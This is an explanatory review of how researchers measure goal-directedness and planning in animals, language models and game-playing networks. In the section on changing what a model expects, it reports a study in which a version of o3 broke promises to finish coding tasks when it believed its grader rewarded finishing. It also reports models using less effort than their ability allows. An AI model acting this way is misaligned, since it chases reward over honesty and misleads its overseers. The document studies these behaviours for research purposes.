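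For example, an environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies that always take the same action in the same state. If one of them is the best policy for 1 in 100,000 randomly drawn reward functions, it comes up about ten times as often as it would if policies were picked at random, so its score is about 10. A stricter version draws *sparse* rewards, which attach value to only a few states. These are simple to state, and Xu and Rivera expect them to favour policies that look further ahead.

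Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly in a large environment, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess how a policy was drawn. If it assigns "goal first" a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In small environments, the most informative feature was whether a policy repeatedly stayed in the same state. Policies that optimized for some reward did this less often and kept more states within reach.

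The results were less clear in Taxi, a game in which a cab delivers passengers. Xu and Rivera scrambled 70 to 80 actions in each trained policy so that the cab got stuck in loops. They expected the classifier to rate the broken policies as less goal-directed, but it rated them about the same as the originals. Xu and Rivera call their Taxi tests inconclusive, and this one suggests that the classifier had learned to recognise something other than the pursuit of a goal.

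They also adapted the idea to a language model, LLaMA-2-7B. They trained some copies on every token (a word or part of a word) of a set of maths answers, and others on one or ten random tokens. A classifier could tell the copies apart from their internal activity, even on a second set of problems. This shows that sparse training leaves a trace, but being trained on fewer tokens is very different from having a goal.

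### Ability and effort

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may want the cheese as much as any other mouse but find it less often. None of these measures fully separates weak ability from the lack of a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

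goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, and a model would average 17 cm if it used its abilities fully. If its towers actually average 16 cm, it scores (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. A second model that builds the same towers but couldn't do any better scores 1.

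Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For a 10 cm block that is 1 cm, and averaging four readings would halve it. There were four tasks:

- In Information Gathering, the model had to measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower.
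- In Cognitive Effort, it knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- In Plan and Execute, it also had to build the two towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it.
- The Combined task was the same, except that the model had to measure the blocks first.

The researchers tested each skill separately to find out what a model could do. To test Information Gathering, for example, they asked the model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

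No model clearly made full use of its abilities on Information Gathering or the Combined task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the margin of error didn't rule out a full score for them. The main problem was that models measured too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote in its chain of thought that it should probably take more readings, but started building anyway.

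The scores also differed from how well the models did the task. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but two scored very high because they built as well in the full task as they did when building was all they had to do. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building on its own but no better than the others in the full task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the measure captures something stable about a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell far short of its estimated ability.

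Language models can also perform worse in long conversations, which might explain the lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so conversation length did not fully explain the lack of effort.

These models are now well behind the best ones, so the method matters more than the ranking. Its weakest assumption is that models use more of their ability on small tasks than on large ones. If a model also underperforms on the subtasks, the estimate of its ability will be too low and its score too high. The score also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may take few readings because it is pursuing brevity instead.

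### Whether the observer supplies the goal

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because goals can be more or less specific. A tennis player may want to win the match or to win it by a certain margin, and an easy victory fits both. A mouse may want a particular piece of cheese or just something to eat. An investigator could replace the cheese with cream cheese to see whether the mouse still comes, but there will always be finer distinctions to test.

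They also construct cases in which pursuing a goal looks the same as acting at random. In one, the maze contains no cheese, so the mouse does equally badly whichever way it goes. In another, the cheese is replaced by a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how one sets up the model. MEG gives 0 in both cases, since every policy has the same expected utility and the most random one is a coin toss. That is the right answer if the score measures evidence, because even if the mouse wanted to reach the black hole, its turns couldn't show it.

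Goal-directedness is harder to measure in a third case, where two mice race for the same cheese and each must guess what the other will do. A mouse that runs away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. The usual causal diagrams describe one decision-maker in an environment that doesn't reason about what the decision-maker will do. Tools from game theory can handle two decision-makers, but they require extra assumptions about what each mouse knows, and the calculations grow rapidly with the number of choices. This limits the current measures for AI systems that interact with people and with each other.

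Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system would not settle the question either, because very different internal states can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and found that classifiers could not identify a network's task from its raw weights. This is only weak evidence that a system's goals cannot be found inside it, because the networks had no actions to choose over time, and a classifier might do better with a network's activity than with its weights.

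Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects to a similar view of agency because it would mean that agency could not be an objective feature of a system. But a measurement can be relative without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground, and everyone who uses the same reference point gets the same answer. Likewise, anyone who chooses the same actions, target and maze will calculate 0.19 for the 80% mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score means little without those choices. They accept that such measures can be useful if people state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

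### Limits of past behaviour

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an investigator may be unable to predict from a system's past behaviour what it will do in a new environment. This is true even if the investigator knows exactly what the system is trying to achieve, and the system is a perfect optimizer with an accurate model of its training environment.

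In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. It has learned exactly how well each one works in its training population, where 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure. Doctors now want to use it for patients on a second drug, which gives everyone that level. Per 100 patients in training, the results were as follows:

| Treatment | Had that level and did well | Had that level and did badly | Had a different level |
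|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 60 |

B looks better, but nobody has seen how the other 60 patients would respond with their blood pressure changed. If the AI believes that all 60 would do well on A and badly on B, it expects A to help 80 patients and B to help 40. If it believes the opposite, it expects A to help 20 and B to help 100. The advantage it expects from B could therefore be anything from −0.4 to +0.8. Both beliefs fit everything the AI has done so far, so an observer can't rule out either treatment.

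An AI's choices are easier to predict when conditions are familiar to it. If 90 of the 100 training patients had already had that blood pressure level, and B helped all 90 while A helped 45, B would be the better choice even if only A would help the other 10. Observing the AI in several environments and knowing which factors influence which also narrow the range of choices it might make. But Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of past behaviour can rule out any choice if the AI learns only that something about patients' blood pressure has changed, and not how.

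They then relax their assumptions. The lower limit on B's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.55 if the AI's model of its training environment is slightly wrong, and to −0.64 in their example if the AI has adopted a goal that usually, but not always, agrees with the intended one. Safety researchers worry about the second case. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, because a system with the wrong goal may behave well when doing so serves that goal.

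The proof supports the earlier objection that testers see a system in only a few of its possible situations. MEG is open to the same objection, since it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the environment where the investigator runs the system. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move leads them to different places. They think methods based on a network's internals might handle this better, though they judged in 2024 that behavioural methods were more practical.

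### A good reflex and a clumsy planner

Behavioural measures and the deliberation test disagree most clearly about two kinds of mouse. The first has a reflex that turns it towards the smell of cheese. It doesn't represent the other corridor or predict what it would find there, but it always gets the cheese, so it scores the maximum of 0.69 nats per fork. The second mouse imagines going down each corridor, predicts whether it would find cheese, and acts on the comparison. Unfortunately, it often loses its place while imagining and picks the right corridor only 60% of the time. Its score is:

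ln 2 − entropy of (0.6, 0.4) = 0.69 − 0.67 = 0.02 nats

The planner passes the deliberation test and the reflex mouse fails it, but the reflex mouse scores more than 30 times as high.

The planner's low score depends on where its errors come from. If it reasoned perfectly but the smell was misleading 40% of the time, an investigator who could record the smell would give it the full 0.69, because it always made the best choice given what it had smelled. Everitt and colleagues' measure gives the planner a score of 1 in either case, as long as it can't do better than 60%. The reflex mouse also gets a score of 1 for achieving 100%, so this measure doesn't show which of them deliberates.

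*Agents and Devices* doesn't use deliberation to separate agents from devices. A mouse that only follows the reflex "turn towards the smell" would probably count as a device, because the rule is short. But AlphaGo's policy network plays Go well even without tree search. Orseau and colleagues describe the network as entirely reactive, yet they think it strongly invites the intentional stance, because "it wants to win" is a much simpler description than a list of its weights. A reflex can therefore look like an agent if it is complicated enough. Xu and Rivera compared policies produced by tree search with the stored-value policies the search started from. Their classifiers gave the two similar ratings, but this was one of the tests they called inconclusive.

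The reflex mouse's high score is correct if the question is whether the mouse is goal-directed, because it reliably gets the cheese and adjusts when the cheese moves to the other side. The planner's low score is easier to misread, because it reflects how slowly the evidence builds up, not how much the planner wants cheese. Watching the reflex mouse at five forks is enough to raise the odds that it is after the cheese by a factor of 20. The same increase for the planner would typically take about 150 forks, and even then an observer would know only that it was after the cheese, not that it had been imagining the corridors.

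## Testing whether an action depends on its expected result

An experimenter could tell the reflex mouse from the clumsy planner by feeding both mice the cheese in another room and then making them sick. Back at the fork, the planner still predicts cheese at the end of one corridor but no longer has a reason to go there. The other mouse, acting purely on reflex, still turns towards the smell. In practice, the smell itself might now put even a reflex mouse off, so psychologists usually train animals to press a lever, which doesn't smell of food.

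### Spoiling the food

Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then let some of the rats eat the pellets and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times. All the rats could then press the lever again, but it delivered nothing. The rats that had learned to associate the pellets with illness pressed less than the others.

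The lever has to deliver nothing during the test because a rat that received spoiled pellets could learn from them to stop pressing, without predicting anything. Experimenters keep the lever out of reach while they spoil the food for the same reason. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, the experimenters retracted the levers and alternated between two foods, following one with lithium chloride and the other with harmless salt water. They used two foods, each with its own lever, partly because a queasy rat might press any lever less. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) explains that a rat that predicts specific results should avoid only the lever for the spoiled food.

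A rat that passes this test must have learned more than a score for pressing the lever. The delivery robot with stored values failed a similar test when it kept turning left for a parcel that was no longer there. But a rat with only one lever can pass without meeting the whole deliberation test, because it may predict what pressing brings without representing anything else it could do.

Long training can remove the effect. Adams (1982) let some rats earn 100 pellets and others 500 before spoiling the food. Only the rats with 100 rewarded presses then pressed less. The others pressed as much as rats whose food was still good, which suggests that pressing had become a habit.

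In later experiments, longer training did not consistently turn planning into habit. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained rats for 2, 8 or 16 days and found that only the 8-day group responded to devaluation. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol still responded to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that overtraining had made people less sensitive to devaluation, but de Wit and colleagues later failed in five attempts to produce habits this way, according to Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* A long training history therefore doesn't show that a system acts from habit.

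### Breaking the link

Contingency degradation leaves the food as attractive as before and changes whether pressing makes a difference. Suppose a press brings a pellet with probability 0.05 in any given second, and no pellets come otherwise. The experimenter then adds free pellets, which arrive with probability 0.05 in each second without a press. The benefit of pressing falls from 0.05 to zero:

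P(pellet if the rat presses) − P(pellet if it does not) = 0.05 − 0.05 = 0

A rat that presses in order to get pellets should now press less, while a rat pressing out of habit should continue. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), a review of how brains make decisions, describes behaviour as deliberative or goal-directed if it changes after either devaluation or degradation. But degradation is weaker evidence of prediction than devaluation is, because the rat has to experience the new arrangement to learn about it. A rat that only stores scores could gradually learn that sitting still brings just as many pellets.

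### After a rare transition

Spoiling a food gives an experimenter only a few minutes of useful data per animal. Daw and colleagues (2011) designed a task that runs a similar test on every trial. A person first chooses between options A and B. Option A leads to a pink state 70% of the time and a blue state 30% of the time, and option B does the reverse. In either state, the person makes a second choice that may pay money. The chances of payment drift slowly between 0.25 and 0.75, so people have to keep learning.

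The revealing trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose someone expects both states to pay with probability 0.5, chooses A, lands in blue against the odds, and wins. They raise their estimate for blue to 0.6. A planner then works out what each first choice is worth:

A = (0.7 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.53

B = (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.57

The planner switches to B because B usually leads to blue. A habitual chooser credits the win to A, the choice that came before it, and picks A again. The table shows what each tends to choose after choosing A.

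| What happened after choosing A | Planner's next choice | Habitual next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pink (common), win | A | A |
| Pink (common), no win | B | B |
| Blue (rare), win | B | A |
| Blue (rare), no win | A | B |

People who know the structure in advance show strong signs of planning, possibly mixed with habit, but planning gains them almost nothing. When Akam and colleagues simulated the task, the planner won on 55.7% of trials, the habitual learner on 55.8% and a player who always guessed on 50%. They then simplified the task to give planning an advantage. Common transitions happened 80% of the time, there was no second choice, and one state gave a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, with these probabilities swapping from time to time. In this version, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and the habitual learner on 59.4%.

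Akam and colleagues then showed that a learner without planning could imitate the planner. It treats the last result as a cue and learns separate scores for A and B after each of the four possible cues. In the simplified task, a win in pink means that the chance of winning there is probably high at the moment, and A usually leads to pink. The learner therefore ends up choosing A after a win in pink or a loss in blue, and B after a win in blue or a loss in pink. These fixed rules reproduce the planner's column of the table exactly, but the learner never predicts where A or B will lead.

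Examining earlier trials can distinguish this learner from a planner, because only the most recent trial affects the learner's choices, whereas a planner's estimates build up over many. A more sophisticated imitator keeps a running estimate of which state currently yields more reward and has a fixed action for each case. Its choices depend on earlier trials much as a planner's do, and it is rewarded about as often. Akam and colleagues could still distinguish the two by fitting a detailed mathematical model of each to the choices, but this method works only if the investigator has thought of the imitator.

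Ordinary reinforcement can produce the planner's pattern in neural networks too. In 2018, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues used a method with no planning component to train a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. When they froze its weights and gave it the two-step task, its choices resembled a planner's. Training might have taught the network to plan or to follow something like the imitators' rules.

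Changing the transitions makes imitation harder. In the version in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, the transitions sometimes reverse, with an announcement, so that A usually leads to blue. The rule "after a win in blue, choose B" then gives the wrong answer. But a network trained on both arrangements could learn a set of rules for each. A harder test would use an announced arrangement that was absent from training, such as both options usually leading to blue. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* warns that changes to the task can alter the pattern expected from each strategy, so investigators also have to recalculate those predictions.

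### Pauses where the path divides

Rats sometimes stop where a maze divides and look one way and then the other before moving on. In the 1930s, Muenzinger and Tolman called this vicarious trial and error, because the rat seemed to try out the paths without walking down them. Rats tend to do it less as a route becomes routine, which fits the idea that habit replaces deliberation.

Brain recordings support this interpretation. The hippocampus contains place cells, and each is most active when the rat is in a particular spot. Researchers can therefore estimate the rat's location from the activity of these cells, much as a probe reads information from a network. Johnson and Redish (2007) found that when rats paused at a choice point, the estimated location moved ahead of the animal, first down one path and then down the other. Kay and colleagues (2020) found that the estimated location could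 alternate between the two paths about eight times a second.

These recordings are some of the most direct evidence that an animal represents its options one after another. They do not establish the control condition, because the rat might choose by some other means while the activity occurs. To test that, researchers have to interfere with the activity. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used this approach in mice performing a version of the two-step task. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, predicted which state an action would lead to. Silencing the region disrupted planning but left intact the simpler tendency to repeat rewarded actions.

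An AI system may also take longer over hard choices, but slowness alone doesn't show that it is deliberating. It is more informative to test whether the extra time improves the choice, and researchers have found that it does in some networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the idea behind these experiments to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. Under this definition, a rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly is not an agent, even though it blocks water as well as a valve, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

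They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse can get the cheese by going the right way without slipping, or by going the wrong way and slipping:

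P(cheese if it goes right) = (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70

P(cheese if it goes left) = (0.75 × 0.1) + (0.25 × 0.9) = 0.30

So the mouse should go right. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only a tenth of the time, the results of going left and right swap, and the mouse should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays put but the mouse starts slipping on the ice three times out of four. If both change, it should go right. A mouse counts as an agent if it changes its policy in this way once it has had the chance to learn about each change.

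The method can also separate ends from means, which a high MEG score could not do. The mouse responds to the ice, but perhaps only because slipping affects whether it gets the cheese. The experimenter can break that connection by giving out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse still adjusts its choice when the ice changes, it must care about its position for some other reason.

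A thermostat fails this test because it would keep turning on the heater in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same of reinforcement learning. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally won't adapt because its weights are frozen.

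If the test includes the process that created the system, the answer depends on where one draws the system's boundary. By contrast, *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) leaves out the creation process and examines whether one can consistently read a machine's internal states as beliefs about a decision problem. Under that approach, one can interpret even a machine with no outputs as taking actions. Whether a finished AI system needs another round of training to adapt matters a good deal to someone who has to predict what it will do when circumstances change.

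Whether a system adapts on the spot or only through retraining is a separate question from whether it acts from habit or deliberation. In a post on agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. Any of the four can satisfy the causal definition if the experimenter waits long enough, so MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how fast a system adapts. A delivery robot that keeps updating its stored scores would eventually adapt to a missing parcel without predicting a result. The heating controller that simulates the next hour passes the deliberation test but fails the causal one, because it would go on simulating a boiler that heats the room even if the boiler no longer did.

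Even a mouse that adapts instantly may not be deliberating. Its best policy is to go right if slipping and finding the cheese on the left are both likely or both unlikely, and to go left otherwise. If it could read the two probabilities off a sign, it could follow this single rule and adapt perfectly without working out the likely result of going either way.

### Spoiling the task for a language model

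A frozen language model can adapt to what it reads in its prompt, so an experimenter can run versions of all these tests without retraining it. For devaluation, the experimenter can change what the user wants while keeping the surroundings the same. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in simulated homes, science laboratories and web shops in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They took situations from recorded runs, substituted a task for which the next recorded action was wrong, and checked whether the model took that action anyway. For example, if the recorded action was to choose a blue product, the new task might ask for a red one.

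They repeated the test while training seven models to copy recorded actions, which is roughly parallel to overtraining. In the simulated homes, Ministral-8B took the outdated action in 6.0% of responses before this training, 14.0% after 20 training updates and 55.0% after 800. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 0.6% to 3.5% and then 14.3%. The rate was higher at the end than before training in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. Some of the increase could occur because training on recorded actions makes a model produce them more often in any task. The fairest comparison is therefore with how often the model takes the same action when that action is right.

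Failure to read the new task doesn't fully explain the result. After training on examples that began by restating the task, Qwen3-8B wrote in one run that it had to put two cellphones in the safe, but then put the one it was holding in a drawer. Stating the goal in a chain of thought is therefore not enough to show that the goal controls the action.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the task with "xxxx", left the history of earlier actions in place, and told the models they could ask for clarification. In the simulated homes, GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking in 81.3% of responses. The rate was 99.7% when the history suggested an obvious next step and 28.9% when it left a choice open. This looks like habit, but the model could sometimes have been guessing the goal from its own earlier actions. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus reasoned that it must have wanted grey curtains because it had just clicked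 on grey, and bought them. The inference is poor, but it is still an attempt to find a goal for the action.

Contingency degradation occurs naturally for language-model agents when a tool stops working. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how the record of a failed call affected the probability that small models would write the same call again. The record made repetition more likely in every model tested, even when the models were told not to repeat themselves. The effect came from the form of the text, not from a failure to understand the error message. A model that continues familiar text can therefore keep calling a broken tool even though it has the information it needs to stop. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) switches which group of tools is reliable several times in one run, so this kind of persistence can be distinguished from slow adaptation to the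 new group.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that a model can also fail because it is not capable enough. Before concluding that a model acts from habit, an experimenter should check that it can complete the new task when nothing in its history suggests the old one.

### Changing what a model expects

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes the experiment closest to the original procedure with rats. The experiment tested whether models do what is rewarded by their grader, an automatic process that scores their outputs. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other set the reverse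 is true. This training took place away from the task, just as the rats' food was spoiled away from the lever. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise and breaking it to finish a coding task.

A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training, without safety training, broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finishing, and 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so in this case more reinforcement made behaviour depend more on its expected reward, the opposite of what Adams found with his overtrained rats.

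Both sets of documents mention honesty and finishing the task, but they differ in who prefers honesty and who prefers finishing the task. The gap therefore can't be explained by the model thinking more about honesty in general. Højmark and colleagues trained the model to hold these beliefs instead of stating them in the prompt, because models might disbelieve an implausible claim or recognise it as a test. The result is good evidence that beliefs about the grader influence the choice, but it doesn't show whether the model predicts the reward for both actions and compares them, or has learned a more direct rule such as "do whatever the grader likes".

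Researchers have also given language models the two-step task. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment in which GPT-3 showed signs of planning when the task was presented as text. But language models are trained on articles about such tasks and how people behave in them, so a model might reproduce the planner's pattern because that is how the text usually continues. Learning within a prompt doesn't require planning either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) found signals inside Llama 3 70B that closely match the errors a stored-value learner uses to correct its scores, and confirmed by intervention that the model used them.

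Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment that guards against this. The experimenter uses rewards to train one copy of an agent briefly and another at length, then makes a reward worthless and tests both copies without feedback. A third copy gets only a written account of the training. If it behaves the same way, the result could have come from a description alone. They also warn that an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways, so the experimenter can learn little from its choices about how it makes them. Their most informative test, which requires finding the pathway that links a cue directly to a response, is to silence that pathway and see whether the agent becomes sensitive to the reward's value again.

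## Evidence from inside game-playing networks

Researchers can silence a pathway in a neural network far more precisely than in a rat's brain, and they can rerun the network from the same starting point with one number changed. They have learned the most this way from networks that play games. The rules of a game determine what each move leads to, so researchers who find an apparent representation of a future position can check it against the real one. Two of the best-studied networks play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban. In these experiments, neither network runs a tree search written by a programmer, so any look-ahead they do was learned in training.

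### Plans for pushing boxes

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards over 250 million moves. Its design, called DRC, has no explicit world model. The network runs three rounds of computation, called ticks, before each move.

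Bush and colleagues set three requirements for planning. An agent must form plans, which are sequences of possible future actions, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. The last requirement resembles the control condition, and the other two cover most of the rest of the deliberation test. But an agent could meet all three by forming a single plan, checking that it works and carrying it out, whereas the deliberation test requires at least two options.

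To look for plans, the researchers first guessed that a Sokoban planner would need to store two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each is recorded as up, down, left or right, or as "never" if the event won't happen again. They trained simple probes on 3,000 games to read both from the network's activity, and tested them on 1,000 others. These probes far outperformed probes that received only the layout of the board, so the network, not the probe, does most of the computation needed to predict the agent's future moves. When the probes' predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets.

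When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a game, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the arrows came to match the agent's later actions more and more closely. This alone doesn't show that the plan got better, since the network could have been settling on a bad one. They also examined snapshots from early in training, and the better the probes could read the arrows in a snapshot, the more extra levels that version solved when given the five steps. The extra time therefore seems to improve the plan as well as settle it.

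The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is less systematic. In one handmade level, the arrows first showed a box going down a short corridor to the nearest target. There, it would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Within a few ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, the arrows first pointed two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. When the experimenters added a wall across a planned route during a game, the arrows changed to a route around it.

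These are individual examples from levels designed to make the plans easy to see, and Bush and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative. It doesn't establish how often the network drops bad plans or good ones. The network also drew paths on boards after the experimenters had removed the agent, when no action was available. Its arrows can therefore represent options it doesn't have, like leaving by the locked door in van Inwagen's example.

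### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In some, the agent had to walk to the boxes by one of the routes. In others, it had to push the last box along one of them. They made 25 levels of each type and turned each into eight by rotating and reflecting it. When they didn't intervene, the agent took the short route.

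The experimenters intervened by adding patterns of activity that the probes had learned to recognise. They added the pattern for "never" on the short route and, at the start of the long route, the pattern for the direction that led along it. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength.

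| Layer of the network | Agent takes long path | With random patterns | Box takes long path | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five sets of patterns. The 98.8% is the most striking, but its baseline varied widely. The five random sets averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one must have succeeded in well over half of the levels. Disturbing the network almost anywhere can evidently push the agent off the short path. The box result in layer 3 is easier to interpret, because random patterns almost never produced it.

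The intervention shows that the represented route controls where the agent goes. It doesn't show that a comparison of routes produced the representation, because the experimenters overwrote the plan and not the reasons for it. If someone replaced "walk" with "bus" in a commuter's mind and the commuter then boarded the bus, this would show that the commuter's decision controls the action, but the original decision to walk could still have come from habit. A more direct test of the control condition would make the network represent the short route as blocked, leave the rest of the plan alone, and check whether the plan switches to the long route.

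### How paths grow and disappear

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) came closer to finding the comparison by tracing the weights of another network with the same design. The network stores its working memory in 96 channels, each holding one number per square. They inspected every channel and found 59 that represent paths. For instance, a high number in a "box down" channel means the agent will push a box on that square downwards. The network builds a plan from these numbers.

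1. Weights that read the board place positive values next to boxes, targets and the agent, which start short pieces of path.
2. Other weights extend each piece, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The extension weights pass these back along the path, so a dead end gradually erases itself and another path can grow.
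4. If two paths leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

The last step comes closest to a comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues tested it in a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths appeared at first, and within two moves one had shut off the other. When the experimenters set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both paths stayed active. The network normally breaks such ties because some of its weights happen to be larger for "down". This is as arbitrary as the rules that Swanepoel and Corks found in ensembles of classifiers.

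The path channels matter for performance. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels could explain part of that gap, but erasing a random 37 of them still cut the rate by 41.3%. By rewriting the channels for box and agent movements, the experimenters could make the agent take a different move that they had chosen in 88.1% of cases. After they made the extension weights 1.4 times as strong, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. This is good evidence that they understood what those weights do.

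The extension weights encode where each push would take a box, so they are part of a world model, and the network favors a path that avoids obstacles over one that runs into them. It therefore compares predicted results, but only crudely. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every move, so a planner that scored its routes would give a longer route a lower score. The values in the path channels do not reflect length. The network still tends to choose short routes because their two halves meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

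They conclude that the network is a real case of what Hubinger and colleagues feared, a trained network that is itself an optimizer. That definition requires the network to represent its objective explicitly. It comes close to doing so for the goal of getting boxes onto targets, since targets produce positive values and obstacles negative ones. But it does not explicitly represent its preference for using few moves. An engineer who wanted to remove that preference would have to change the rate at which paths grow.

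### Two turns ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. It normally combines the network with a tree search, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and every layer has separate activity for each of the 64 squares. Even without search, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

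The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line. They kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of the network did not, since those were the most likely to need look-ahead. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate on the third move, counting each player's turn as a move. If the network looks ahead, its activity for the h4 square should already affect its choice of the knight move.

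To test this, the experimenters made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that altered Leela's answer a lot and the weaker network's very little. They ran Leela on the changed board and copied its activity for one square into a run on the original board. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability Leela gives to the correct move. In layer 10, copying the activity for the third move's square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. They also found the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle, leaving out the first move's square and the square they had changed. Copying the activity for that square lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, enough to take 50% down to 37%.

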